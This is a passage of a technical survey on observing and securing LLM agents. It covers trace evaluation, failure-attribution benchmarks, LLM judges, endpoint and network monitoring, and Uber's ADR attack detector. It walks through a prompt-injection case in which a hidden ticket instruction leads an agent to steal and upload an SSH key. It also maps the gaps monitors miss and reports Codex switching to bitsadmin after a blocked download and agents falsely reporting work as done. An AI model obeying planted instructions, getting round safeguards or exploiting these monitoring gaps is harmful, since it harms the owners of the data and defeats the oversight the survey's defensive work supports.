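A **regression test** runs the old and new versions on the full dataset, including the cases the old version handled correctly. LangSmith's comparison view marks improvements in green and regressions in red. Agents vary from run to run, as Yagubyan found, so one run per test case is weak evidence, and several would be better.

After release, an online evaluator written for this particular problem continues to score live traces in case it returns.

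### Insights and Engine

A person can do all of this by hand for one failure, but not for thousands of traces a day. LangSmith has two features that automate parts of the work. Most of what is known about them comes from LangChain.

Insights groups traces by topic and behaviour and writes a summary of common uses and failures. LangChain presents it as a way to find patterns nobody has defined in advance. Insights would probably put the coat request in a large group of questions about returns, where little would distinguish it from those answered correctly.

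Engine, which LangChain launched in May 2026, is an agent that reads traces, evaluator scores and, with permission, the monitored agent's source code. It looks for tool errors, failed evaluations, unusual delays or token counts, negative feedback and requests the monitored agent wasn't built to handle. When several traces share a problem, Engine groups them into one named issue, suggests a cause, drafts a change to the code or prompt, and proposes an online evaluator and new test cases. A developer decides whether to accept them. According to VentureBeat's *LangSmith Engine closes the agent debugging loop automatically*, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are also building observability and evaluation into their own platforms.

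Saltzgaber and Tannyhill (2026), in *New in LangSmith Engine*, claim that Engine scanned more than 60 million traces between May and August and found over 20,000 issues, roughly one for every 3,000 traces. They also claim that it more than doubled its score on IssueBench, LangChain's internal test of how well it finds and groups problems. The announcement doesn't give the scores themselves, and doubling from 10% to 20% would mean something very different from doubling from 45% to 90%. These figures also don't measure how many problems Engine missed.

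In August, Saltzgaber and Tannyhill listed automatic testing of Engine's fixes as future work. LangChain now advertises fixes "built, tested, and validated by Engine" on its product page. Developers should still run their own regression tests, because if Engine misdiagnoses a problem, its proposed test cases would contain the same error.

### Sampling

Judging every trace with a language model is expensive. Sauron's assessment of 100 tasks cost $298, or about $3 per task. At that price, the shop would pay $6,000 a day to judge 2,000 traces. Platforms therefore let customers score only a fraction of their traces. LangChain's *Online evaluations* describes filters, a sampling rate and a spending limit. *Configure evaluator downsampling*, from Fiddler, another monitoring company, uses 10% as its example rate.

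Suppose 10 of the day's traces are faulty and the platform picks each trace for scoring with a probability of 10%. On average it will pick one faulty trace. But each faulty trace has a 90% chance of escaping, so the chance that all ten escape is

0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

So even a perfect judge would find no faulty traces on about one day in three. If the judge detects only 70% of the faulty traces it scores, the chance of finding none rises to 0.93^10, or about 48%. With a perfect judge, the shop would need to score about 26% of its traces to have a 95% chance of finding at least one faulty trace.

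A 10% sample is adequate for finding a persistent fault within days. If ten traces a day are faulty, the chance that a perfect judge reviewing the sample misses all 70 in a week is 0.9^70, or less than 0.1%. But the sample is a poor safeguard against a single disastrous run, which it misses nine times out of ten.

It is better to run code checks on every trace, since they take little compute, and to send the judge every trace that contains an error, a complaint or a risky tool call, plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample is still necessary because the filters select only the kinds of problems someone expected.

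### Finding the faulty step

After an evaluator flags a trace, someone has to find the step that went wrong. Two benchmarks from May 2025 tested whether language models could do this.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) presents 148 traces in OpenTelemetry format. Of these, 117 came from agents answering research questions in the GAIA test, and 31 came from an agent fixing software bugs in the SWE-bench Lite test. Four annotators with software experience marked 841 errors and sorted them into categories such as misreading a tool's output or ignoring an instruction. Annotating one trace took 30 to 40 minutes.

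A model taking the test has to name both the span that contains an error and the error's category. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, recovered 18% of these pairs on the research traces and 5% on the software traces. Length was part of the problem, since the software traces averaged more than 600,000 tokens and three of the eight models could not fit them into their input.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced the Who&When benchmark, with 184 failures from 127 systems in which several agents work together. The task is to name the agent responsible and the decisive step. A step is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success, and if several steps qualify, the earliest one counts. In symbols, let Z equal 1 for a failed run and 0 for a successful one, let τ be the original run, and let τ(t) be the same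 run with the mistake at step t corrected and the later steps adjusted accordingly. The decisive step is then

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ(t)) = 0 }.

Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the logs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their initial labels. The best automated method for naming the agent was right 53.5% of the time, and the best method for naming the step was right only 14.2% of the time.

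Scores on both benchmarks have risen considerably. Sauron, which checks each claim about a trace against the source before accepting it, scored highest on TRAIL. On Who&When, *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) had a model map which earlier steps each step used information from, then follow the map from suspicious steps to their sources and effects.

Among newer benchmarks, Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failures. To produce them, its makers inserted one error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed (*ReCast*, 2026). Traverse, built by Rahman and colleagues, uses mistakes that agents made on their own, often in runs of dozens of steps, and the task is to find the first mistake in each run.

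| Benchmark | What the model must name | 2025 | 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRAIL, research traces | Span and error category | 18% | 44% (Sanayei and colleagues) |
| TRAIL, software traces | Span and error category | 5% | 10% (Sanayei and colleagues) |
| Who&When | Decisive step | 14% | 53% (Deng and colleagues) |
| Who&When Pro, 300 text traces | Inserted error | – | 80% (Deng and colleagues) |
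| Traverse, software engineering | First mistake | – | 27% (Rahman and colleagues) |
| Traverse, terminal tasks | First mistake | – | 32% (Rahman and colleagues) |

Much of the progress seems to come from better procedures around the model. When Sanayei and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a TRAIL trace in a single pass, it recovered only 22% of the pairs on the research traces. That is not far above the 2025 record, though small differences in scoring make the comparison inexact. Within Sauron, the same model recovered 44%. Deng and colleagues got their best result with GLM-5.2, but that model found just 18% of the decisive steps in Who&When if it read each log in a single pass. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) likewise found that larger models are not consistently better at this task when simply asked for the faulty step.

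The 80% on Who&When Pro is the least informative figure for a company trying to explain real failures, because the benchmark's errors were inserted into otherwise successful runs. Such errors are apparently much easier to spot than those agents make themselves. GLM-5.2 found about 70% of the inserted errors in a single reading, compared with 18% of the natural ones in Who&When.

Traverse is closer to ordinary use. None of the six general-purpose models that Rahman and colleagues tested on it found the first mistake in even a third of the software or terminal runs. These models, which include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, are older than the one behind Sauron. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports similar figures for a method designed for long runs, which averaged 34% accuracy across several benchmarks and 24% on software tasks that averaged 120 steps. GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake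 in 49% of Traverse's software runs. That accuracy would save a developer a lot of reading, but it isn't enough for software that repairs agents without supervision.

These benchmarks also use finished traces, as *CatchBench* (2026) notes for several, so they provide little evidence about whether a judge could stop an agent in time.

### Why the cause is harder to find than the failure

Detecting a failure requires a yes-or-no judgment, while locating it means picking out the faulty step from perhaps 30 or 100. A failing test at the end of a run shows that something went wrong, but the mistake may have happened much earlier.

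In an example Deng and colleagues give from Who&When, one agent retrieved a table of film rankings at step 12, and a second agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16. The answer at step 19 was therefore five films instead of six. The wrong number first appears in the output of step 19, so to blame step 16, a judge has to go back to the table and notice that the second agent overlooked a film.

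Mistakes also lead to more mistakes. In Traverse's software runs, 40% of steps that followed a wrong step were also wrong, compared with 3% of steps that followed a correct one. A failed run may contain many bad steps, most of them consequences of the first. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause", and that even a complete record may fit several explanations.

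Saying that a step caused a failure implies that the run would have gone differently without it, but sometimes no single step made the difference. Rahman and colleagues found no turning point in about 43% of failed runs. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, replayed 596 failures by simulated customer-service agents and found that an action had made the goal impossible to reach in only 66 of them. In most of the others, the agent gave up while the task was still possible.

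This also affects benchmark scores. Where no action had put the goal out of reach, Naagarajan and Streif by convention labelled the point where the agent gave up as the decisive step, which is usually at the end of the run. On three of their test sets, a rule that always named the last step was right between 67% and 96% of the time and beat every method they tried. On the part of Who&When with hand-built agents, the same rule scores 12%, while the best method in the original paper scored under 9%. The 53% that Deng and colleagues reached is far above what such a rule could achieve on Who&When, so their method does seem able to find decisive steps.

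Detection scores need the same scrutiny. In Rahman and colleagues' benchmark, 51% of the software runs and 75% of the terminal runs had failed, so a judge that called every run a failure would reach an F1 of 68% and 86%. The best models scored only 70% and 88%. Rahman and colleagues conclude from the models' scores that detecting a failure is much easier than locating the faulty step. Detection is easier in principle, since anyone who correctly names the faulty step has also detected the failure, but these models were still not very good at it. On software runs, GPT-5.5 caught 82% of failures, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of failures.

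False alarms matter more when failures are rare. Naagarajan and Streif built a detector that compares a model's internal activity with its activity in successful runs. They set the threshold to flag 10% of successful runs. When 1% of runs failed, only 6% of the alerts were correct, or about six of the roughly 105 alerts in 1,000 runs. They recommend using such a detector to decide which traces people should read first.

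Developers can avoid some guesswork by causing a failure deliberately. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that inserts a known fault, such as a delayed message or a malformed tool result, and lets developers compare the trace with a normal one. In a system of agents that write software together, delaying one message by a second lengthened the run by an average of 59 seconds. The median increase was about 7 seconds, so a few very slow runs account for much of the average, and some of the difference may be ordinary variation. Injecting faults shows developers where their system is fragile, but it doesn't explain a failure that has already happened.

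### Can one model judge another?

LLM judges are language models too, so a judge built on the same model as the agent may misread a document in the same way and approve the result. Sanayei and colleagues cite research showing that judges can favor their own writing and that an answer's length and position can affect their judgments. A judge may also accept an agent's false report that it has finished the job, and the agent's stated reasoning may not reflect what drove its choices. If developers train the agent on the judge's scores, they can end up rewarding convincing reports instead of good work.

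Naagarajan and Streif's results support the objection. They asked a model from the Mistral family to identify failed customer-service runs, and it called 99% of all runs failures. Based on its confidence scores, the probability that it rated a random failure as more suspicious than a random success was 0.43, below the 0.5 expected by chance. The judge and the agent came from different model families, so using a different company's model isn't enough to fix the problem. They also cite work by Advani in which none of five judges, with five styles of prompt, scored above 0.65 on a similar test.

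One reply is **calibration**. LangChain's *Continuously improve agent quality* concedes that LLM judges "don't always get it right" and recommends sending samples to human reviewers, who mark where they disagree. This shows how often the judge errs, and a company can then correct its totals:

true failure rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate).

If a judge flags 12% of traces, and human labels show that it catches 80% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of good runs, the true failure rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05), or about 9%. This corrects the overall rate but doesn't show which verdicts were wrong. It also assumes that the human reviewers are right, and the experts who annotated Who&When were uncertain about some of their labels, which suggests that reviewers will sometimes be wrong.

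Narrower criteria help because they leave less room for interpretation. Sanayei and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to update a report on household spending. If the judge is asked whether the agent did a good job, it may accept the agent's "Done" as proof. Asking whether the Amazon total in the report matches the account data makes the judge compare $1,147 in the report with $1,832.48 in the account. Sauron's verdicts differed from the human labels on only 65 of the 2,586 criteria, and all but three of those differences were about how to read the criterion, not what the evidence showed. All 100 tasks came from one model working as a personal assistant, so this level of agreement may not carry over to other work.

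**Executable checks** use code instead of a model to evaluate traces. A few lines of code can compare the country in get_return_policy with the delivery address on every coat order, at almost no cost. However, code catches only the problems its author anticipated. Rahman and colleagues searched their traces for unsafe actions using text patterns and missed 77% of those that a full reading found.

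The objection is strong against a judge that receives a conversation and a vague question, but much weaker against one that must support each verdict with evidence. The judge also needs access to that evidence. In Naagarajan and Streif's customer-service runs, success depended on the final contents of a database, and a failed run could end with the same polite message as a successful one. The surest way to check whether the support agent cancelled a subscription is to look in the billing system.

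## What endpoint and network tools see of an agent

A billing system's records are good evidence because they don't come from the agent. When an agent runs commands on a computer, the operating system and the network can provide the same kind of independent evidence, and companies that use EDR and NDR already collect it.

### How EDR works

EDR uses a sensor, a program that runs on each device. Microsoft Defender's sensor collects data on running processes, network traffic, user behaviour and changes to the registry (the database of Windows settings). A cloud service checks this data against signatures of known threats and analyses it with behavioural models. If the service detects a threat, it raises an alert and can start an automatic response. EDR products can block a single action, kill a process or isolate the whole device.

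Most of the records describe processes, which are running programs. Each process has a name, a command line, a user account and a parent process that started it. An analyst can follow the parent links from a suspicious download back through a shell to the coding agent that started the shell. CrowdStrike, a large EDR vendor, promotes its sensor for monitoring agents because it captures the commands, scripts, file activity and network connections of every application on the device.

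A detection rule checks such records for a specified condition. Elastic's *GenAI Process Accessing Sensitive Files* (2025), last updated in September 2026, raises a high-severity alert when a process with the name of a known AI program (such as claude, cursor or codex) opens, creates or changes a file with a sensitive name (such as credentials or Login Data). According to Elastic's documentation, the rule runs every five minutes, so it alerts an analyst after the activity has happened and doesn't prevent it. Other rules run on the device itself and can block an action as it starts.

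### What NDR can read in encrypted traffic

Nearly all traffic between agents and models uses TLS, the encryption behind "https" addresses, so an NDR sensor can't read the prompts or replies. Some companies decrypt traffic at their own proxy, where prompts become readable. Otherwise, the sensor shows only the addresses at each end, the time, and the size and direction of each packet.

Network tools can usually see the name of the server an agent connects to. *RFC 9849*, a standard announced in March 2026 by the internet standards body IETF, calls this name perhaps the most sensitive information that TLS 1.3 leaves unencrypted. It defines an extension called Encrypted Client Hello to hide the name. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) notes that even with the extension, the server's address or the device's earlier request to look up its name may still reveal which server it is.

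*A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) used packet sizes and timing to identify the model behind a service, the category of a prompt and the task that a group of agents was working on. It reports a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each model) of 97.7% for identifying the model. It also cites earlier work by Weiss and colleagues, who reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from the sizes of its encrypted messages. These methods need a recording point on the network and specially trained models. They return a probability and can't identify the process or the user.

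In network monitoring generally, connections from an approved application and an employee's home-made script look much alike if both call the same model provider. The sensor may miss traffic from a laptop outside the company network, and an agent that uses a model on the same machine produces no model traffic to inspect.

### A ticket, a key and a web request

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes Uber's system for detecting attacks on agents, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize a ticket from an issue tracker. The agent reads SSH key files, which let their holder log in to other computers, and makes a web request.

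Suppose that the ticket contains a hidden instruction, that the agent prints the key with the command cat, and that it sends the key to an outside server with curl, a common download and upload tool. The two kinds of record might then look like this:

| What happened | EDR and NDR | Full agent trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user asks for a summary | EDR: the agent's process is running. NDR: encrypted traffic to the model provider | The request, word for word |
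| The agent fetches the ticket | EDR: a connection from the agent to the ticket service. NDR: the same connection, with its size and time | The tool call and the ticket's text, including the hidden instruction |
| The agent reads the key | EDR: the agent started a shell, which started cat with the path of the key. NDR: nothing | The command and its output, which is the key itself |
| The agent sends the key | EDR: a curl process, its command line and the destination. NDR: a short upload to an unfamiliar address | The command and the server's reply |
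| The agent answers | NDR: more encrypted traffic from the model provider | The summary, which may not mention the key |

The agent loop sends each tool result back to the model, so the key reaches the model provider before the agent runs curl. This leak is easy to overlook. In the NDR record, it appears as another encrypted request to a familiar address, a few hundred bytes longer than it would be without the key.

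Elastic's rule would not fire on this theft because it checks the name of the process that opens the file, which here is cat, not claude. The rule would also miss the theft if the agent opened the file itself, because its list of sensitive file names omits id_rsa and id_ed25519, the usual names of private SSH keys, although its description mentions SSH keys. On Linux, the sensor reports when a process creates a file but not yet when it opens one. A broader rule could flag any read of a private key by a program other than the SSH software, or any command line that contains the key's path. It would catch this theft without information about the ticket.

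### The argument for agent-specific tracing

Vendors and researchers often describe agents as a blind spot for EDR. Their argument has roughly this form:

1. To the operating system, a harmful action by an agent can look the same as a legitimate one.
2. EDR judges by such actions.
3. The difference lies in the user's request and in the steps that led to the action.
4. Therefore, EDR alone cannot reliably tell harmful and legitimate actions apart.

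*Your Security Stack Was Built for a Different Attacker*, by the agent security vendor Zenity, makes the strongest claim that harmful and harmless agent actions look alike. It says a curl request that steals credentials is "identical at the process level" to one that fetches documentation. This is an exaggeration, because the two commands have different arguments and contact different servers, and EDR can record both. They become hard to distinguish if the agent puts the upload inside a script whose contents the sensor doesn't keep, or sends the data to a service the monitored company uses every day. Zenity's other example, an agent that leaks credentials through a Slack connection it has permission to use, is much more convincing.

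Legitimate actions can also look like attacks. Elastic points to a command that prints Claude Code's login token from the Mac's password store, which looks like theft but is documented behaviour of the program. Sophos' *When AI agents look like attackers* (2026) examined a week of Windows data from June 2026 in which coding agents set off rules written for human intruders. Rules about credential access accounted for 56.2% of the blocks and rules about running programs for 28.8%, measured by the number of machines affected. Sophos gives no absolute numbers and describes the change in what counts as normal activity as "not large yet".

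In one Sophos case, OpenAI's Codex tried to download a Python installer from the official website with certutil, a Windows certificate tool that intruders often misuse for downloads. After Sophos blocked several attempts, the agent switched to bitsadmin, another Windows tool, and Sophos blocked that too. Trying one tool after another used to be a good sign of a human attacker at the keyboard, but coding agents also do it whenever a command fails.

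Some actions deserve an alert whatever the reason for them. In one case, an add-on for coding agents used a Windows command shell to decrypt a browser's stored credentials so that the agent could operate websites. Sophos considers this almost certainly benign but still thinks it was right for the rule to block it. It takes the same view of programs that write to the startup folder, whose contents Windows runs at every login. A company can reasonably forbid such actions to all agents and enforce the ban without knowing what the user asked for.

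EDR can base its detections on a whole sequence of actions, the reputation of files and servers, and the chain of parent processes. Elastic used this evidence to reconstruct a Claude Code session on a Mac on 23 July 2026. The agent had started with a setting that reduces requests for human approval. Shells running under it logged in to a web page through a free tunnelling service, which gives a program on a laptop a public address, and fetched figures on spending. The session opened another tunnel, then installed startup entries that would keep the tunnels running after a reboot and check every 60 seconds that the public page still responded. One of Elastic's ordinary rules, which detects persistence set up by an AI tool, raised an alert.

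All of this came from the machine-level record, which wasn't enough to show what the session was for. Elastic concludes that the data fit either a developer managing a private dashboard remotely with an agent's help or something more serious. It advises keeping the alert and recording both explanations.

A trace would probably have helped here by showing whether the user asked to publish the dashboard. If so, an analyst could rule out a hidden instruction in a web page as the source of the idea. But a request doesn't always show whether an action is harmful, because an intruder using a developer's account or a dishonest employee could have typed it. A harmless request can also lead to a harmful action. CrowdStrike's *AIDR* (2026) describes an agent that was assigned to share some data and tried to put sensitive company files in a public repository. In that case the destination was the problem,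 and EDR or NDR could have recorded it.

So EDR alone can't reliably separate an agent that follows its user from one that follows a planted instruction, because the two may run the same commands. Li and colleagues go further and call it "impossible" to tell malicious from benign behaviour without the prompts, reasoning and tool calls. The theft of the SSH key is a counterexample, since few people would accept that summarising a ticket, or almost any other task, requires an agent to send a private key to a stranger's server.

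Context also affects how much work the alerts cause. On the devices CrowdStrike monitors, agent activity generates leads for its threat hunters at 2.5 times the rate of human activity. The company doesn't say how many of these leads were real attacks. If most were like the Python installer, analysts who could see the user's request would be able to close many of them quickly.

### What endpoint tools do better

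The strongest argument for EDR is that it covers programs nobody set up for monitoring. A developer who writes a quick 30-line agent is unlikely to add tracing, but the EDR sensor still records the agent's processes and connections. Agent-level collection tends to miss this kind of unmanaged use. Elastic's hooks, for example, record nothing when an employee uses Cursor through a personal account, and a developer with administrator rights can delete them.

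EDR also doesn't depend on the agent's own account of its actions, so the sensor's records aren't biased by the agent's goals or by web pages that might mislead the model.

EDR can also block a harmful action before it succeeds. In a case Elastic reviewed on another device, a Cursor session tried to dump decrypted passwords from the Mac's password store, apparently to find access tokens for the project tracker Linear and for MCP services. The endpoint software blocked the dump. Li and colleagues' sensor collects agent transcripts once an hour, which is often enough for an investigation but too slow to stop a theft that takes seconds. Uber uses hooks inside the agents to block actions immediately.

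Blocking one command may not stop the agent, as the Codex case shows, so the security team needs to either write rules for the alternatives too or end the process.

### Finding agents that nobody approved

Before a company can monitor an agent, it has to know that the agent exists. Canale and Soulis studied this problem on Windows in November 2026. They begin with what they call a behavioural twin, a program that does the same things as an agent but communicates with an ordinary service instead of a model. Let β(p) be the behaviour of a program p, meaning its processes, commands and pattern of connections, and let ι(p) be the identity of its software and of the services it contacts. Programs a and b are twins if

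β(a) = β(b) and ι(a) ≠ ι(b).

A detector that uses only β must give both programs the same verdict. If one is an agent and the other is not, the detector either misses the agent or raises a false alarm. Canale and Soulis admit that this result is trivial, and that a richer description of behaviour, including the rhythm of a model's streamed output, might separate many real agents from real scripts.

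Their own tool, Agent Detector, therefore combines behaviour with identity. It checks whether a process has a connection to a known model service and whether that process, or one it started, has opened a shell. It also checks installed programs, settings and Windows' history of recently run programs. Its catalogue lists 39 AI tools and 184 entries for model services and related sites. The tool never reads prompts or files, and it never blocks anything but shows the user a notice about company policy to acknowledge.

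The test used 12 artificial agents, 3 AI components that weren't agents and 9 harmless workloads, among them 3 behavioural twins. The agents were short scripts that contacted real services with invalid keys and sent harmless commands to a shell or, in one case, drove a browser. Canale and Soulis ran everything five times with ordinary user rights and five times as administrator, all on one laptop. For comparison, they also tried a list of known program names and two simple behavioural rules. With ordinary rights, the verdicts in most of the five runs were:

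| Detector | Agents found, of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, of 9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known program names | 0 | 0 |
| Script interpreter with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 9 | 4 |
| Any program with an encrypted web connection and a shell | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

Both behavioural rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary JavaScript package installation. On the laptop, the broader rule also flagged the code editor and Windows Explorer. Both rules missed an agent that used a local model and another that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

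Agent Detector's perfect score overstates its performance, as Canale and Soulis acknowledge. They had corrected two of its rules after earlier versions failed on some of the same test cases, and each scan ran within seconds of an agent starting. Even so, it found two of the 12 agents in only three of five runs.

One of these used OpenAI's service, which shares its network addresses with unrelated sites. The tool recognises such a connection from Windows' temporary list of recently looked-up server names, where OpenAI's entry lasts at most 60 seconds. In a separate experiment with four providers that share addresses in this way, the agents stayed connected for six minutes, but the tool could no longer identify any of the connections after 295 seconds. An hourly scan would usually miss an agent that keeps one connection open. Anthropic publishes an address range reserved for its service, so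 connections to it remain recognisable.

The other unstable case was an agent that connected only now and then. The tool missed it in all five runs with administrator rights, which lowered the tool's score to 11 of 12. The cause was a coincidence of timing, not the change in user rights, so Canale and Soulis repeated the test with scans at random moments. The tool then found the agent in 15 of 40 scans.

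If hourly scans have the same chance of success, an agent that works like this for an eight-hour day would escape all eight with a probability of

(1 − 15/40)^8 ≈ 0.02.

An employee who used the agent for only an hour would go unnoticed more often than not. Detection is even less likely with a provider that shares its addresses, because the monitoring tool must catch the connection and a shell at the same moment. It did so in only 4 of the 40 scans, so the chance of going undetected all day would be at least 0.9^8, or about 43%.

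Agent Detector completely missed three kinds of agent: one that reached its model through an unknown intermediary, one that ran for five seconds between scans, and one inside WSL 2, a Linux system that runs in a virtual machine on Windows. EDR products and Microsoft's free tool Sysmon can record continuously, which should catch the five-second agent. Canale and Soulis suggest a rule for programs that look up a model service and then start a shell, but they didn't test it.

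Commercial tools rely more on lists of products. Microsoft says Defender discovers more than 20 local agents on Windows and macOS, including Claude Code, Cursor and OpenClaw. A list like this won't include an agent that an employee wrote themselves.

The study supports endpoint monitoring more than its argument about twins might suggest, because the identity of the remote service separated agents from their twins, and the machine-level record includes that identity. This doesn't help with prompt injection, though. An agent has the same name and contacts the same model provider whether it is following its user or controlled by a malicious ticket. If the attacker also directs the stolen data to a service the company normally uses, the normal and hijacked runs can match in both behaviour and identity.

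### Laptops and other companies' clouds

This monitoring requires the agent to run on a device where the company can install a sensor, and many agents don't. For example, GitHub's cloud coding agent edits files and runs tests on remote machines. Canale and Soulis excluded such agents from their study because they leave no trace on the laptop.

If the agent with the ticket ran in an outside provider's cloud, the company's EDR would record only the browser or application that contacted the service. The shell, the file and the outgoing request would all be on the provider's machines. The agent couldn't read the SSH keys on the user's laptop unless somebody had given it access, but it might hold a password or token for the company's code or customer records. The company would have to rely on the provider's traces and the logs of any service the agent entered.

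Network tools can still observe the encrypted traffic between the user and the hosted agent. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) found that agents leave recognisable patterns in the volume and timing of this traffic. Canale and Soulis report that the paper's method identified which agent had produced a traffic recording, with an F1 score of 0.866. The method would not reveal which files the agent had opened, and an outsider on the same network could also use it.

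Some platforms let a security product inspect actions before they happen. Microsoft's *Protect your environment in real-time during agent runtime* describes how Defender checks each tool call before an agent built on Copilot Studio makes it. The customer can stop the call without a sensor on the machine, but only at the points that the platform opens to inspection. A company that runs its own agent on a rented cloud server is in a better position, since it can usually install EDR as it would on a laptop.

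### Security vendors add prompts and tool calls

EDR vendors have responded by collecting the agent-level record themselves. CrowdStrike calls the new category AI detection and response (AIDR). Its first AIDR product became generally available in December 2025 and added on-device protection in March 2026 (SiliconANGLE, *CrowdStrike launches Falcon Guardian to police AI agents at the endpoint*, 2026). In September, CrowdStrike (2026) introduced its successor, Falcon Guardian, which connects the user's prompt, the identity in use and the agent's tool calls to the resulting actions on the system. Administrators can list the agents they permit, and Guardian blocks the rest. A gateway for model and MCP traffic was still in testing at launch.

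In the ticket example, such a product could show the request for a summary, the hidden instruction and the curl process in one chain. An analyst with separate tools would have to match them by time, machine and command line.

Microsoft Defender has a similar check, still in preview, for Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. It uses the agents' hooks to scan the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs and each tool result afterwards. In Microsoft's example, a documentation page contains hidden text that tells the agent to send a file of passwords to an outside address. Defender finds the instruction in the tool result and blocks the action before any data leaves the device. Administrators can instead record such events without blocking them, and Microsoft recommends starting this way.

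Elastic used the Elastic Agent, a program its security team already had on every device, to collect Cursor tool calls. The script puts the events in the same format as Elastic's other security data, so an analyst can search a tool call alongside the processes and connections on that machine. Elastic also suggests looking for gaps in the agent-level records by using an endpoint tool to find devices that have Cursor installed but send no hook events.

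These additions inherit the limits of hooks. An EDR vendor may have deep access to the operating system, but it still depends on the agent's developer for access to the prompt.

The vendors also have an interest in how customers understand the gap. CrowdStrike's *Introduction to AIDR* warns that EDR cannot evaluate whether a prompt contains malicious instructions, while its July article promotes the existing sensor as having "already observed the relevant process-level behaviors". Both statements can be true, because a sensor can record a process without understanding a prompt. They also suit a company that wants its EDR customers to buy another product without switching suppliers. Zenity sells agent monitoring and has reason to stress what EDR misses, while Sophos sells endpoint protection and has reason to stress that its existing rules work "exactly as designed". Neither CrowdStrike's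 July article nor its Guardian announcement reports how many attacks on agents ordinary EDR missed, or how many of those the new product would have caught.

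## Detecting attacks from agent telemetry

Security teams that collect prompts and tool calls still have to find the attacks in them. A developer debugging an agent usually starts from a trace that somebody has already flagged. With no such flag, a security detector has to find a rare malicious session among thousands of ordinary ones in the same data, and the attacker may have worded the instructions to look harmless. A LangSmith trace of the ticket example would contain all the evidence of the theft, but nobody would get an alert unless a developer had written an evaluator for it.

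### How Uber's ADR works

Uber has published an unusually detailed account of Agentic AI Detection and Response (ADR), a system that uses agent telemetry to detect attacks. Li and colleagues describe three parts: a sensor, a two-stage detector and a tool that invents attacks for testing.

The hourly sensor reads the files in which Cursor, Cline and Claude Code store their history. It joins the entries into sessions, each with the user's prompts, the model's reasoning, the tool calls and their results. It also lists the MCP servers and software packages on the machine. Each run takes about 0.2 seconds. Uber's *ADR Sensor*, the documentation for the public version, also lists OpenAI's Codex and Claude Desktop as supported. Li and colleagues considered a gateway instead, but it would have required changes to the agents and missed the information about the machine.

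In the published tests, GPT-4o does the triage. It checks each session for signs such as permission changes, requests involving passwords, or risky combinations of individually harmless steps. It dismisses clearly harmless sessions and passes the rest to Claude Sonnet 4. The second model can consult the source code of the MCP tools involved, a collection of known attack techniques, and the company's security policies. The source code matters because a tool described as a document formatter might also upload the documents.

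The third part, the Explorer, works before deployment. Its agents create variants of known attacks, run them in a sandbox and score each one with

F = ε × σ × τ^1.2,

where ε is how far the attack progressed, σ is how harmless it looked and τ is how much damage it could do. The highest-scoring variants become the starting point for the next round. The Explorer adds its most useful discoveries to the collection of attack techniques that the second model consults.

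### Results on ADR-Bench

Li and colleagues tested the detector on their own benchmark, ADR-Bench, which has 42 malicious and 260 harmless tasks. The tasks involve 133 MCP servers and average 28.5 tool calls each. The attacks come from older benchmarks, published incidents and Uber's security work, and GPT-4 wrote some of the harmless tasks. They also tested the detector on AgentDojo, a public benchmark of prompt injections hidden in emails, web pages and tool results.

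Three other guardrails were run for comparison. Meta's LlamaFirewall combines a small classifier model with fixed rules. GuardAgent uses GPT-4o to check an agent's behaviour against 47 security policies. ALRPHFS compares behaviour with 301 learned attack patterns and sends ambiguous cases to Claude Sonnet 4.

| Detector | ADR-Bench: attacks caught, of 42 | ADR-Bench: false alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 38 | AgentDojo: false alarms, of 55 |
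| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

ADR missed a third of the 42 attacks in ADR-Bench. With so few attacks, its true detection rate on similar ones could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 79%. It caught all nine attacks that bypassed security controls or disrupted operations, but only one of the five in which an agent abused its permissions. Such abuse can look much like ordinary work because the agent is using access that somebody gave it.

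The benchmark also favored ADR, because the same team built both and ADR's collection of attack techniques follows the same classification as the benchmark's attacks. On AgentDojo, which other researchers built, ADR's lead was much smaller. ALRPHFS caught 32 of the 38 attacks with the same number of false alarms as ADR.

A guardrail that does poorly on one benchmark can do well on another. *LatentRiskBench* (2026) compared six guardrails on business tasks, and GuardAgent performed best. It cut the share of workflows that ended in a policy violation from 87% to 3%, and the agents still completed 94% of their tasks. Since GuardAgent caught only nine of 42 attacks on another benchmark, its performance seems to depend heavily on the tasks and on how the testers set it up.

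Li and colleagues also removed parts of ADR one at a time. They report most of the results as rates, so the counts below are the whole numbers that fit those rates. One or two malicious tasks seem to be missing from some runs.

| Version of ADR | Attacks caught | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 28 of 42 | 0 |
| Without triage | 33 of 41 | 2 |
| Without source code | 24 of 42 | 5 |
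| Without known attack techniques | 24 of 41 | 2 |
| Without company policies | 27 of 40 | 0 |

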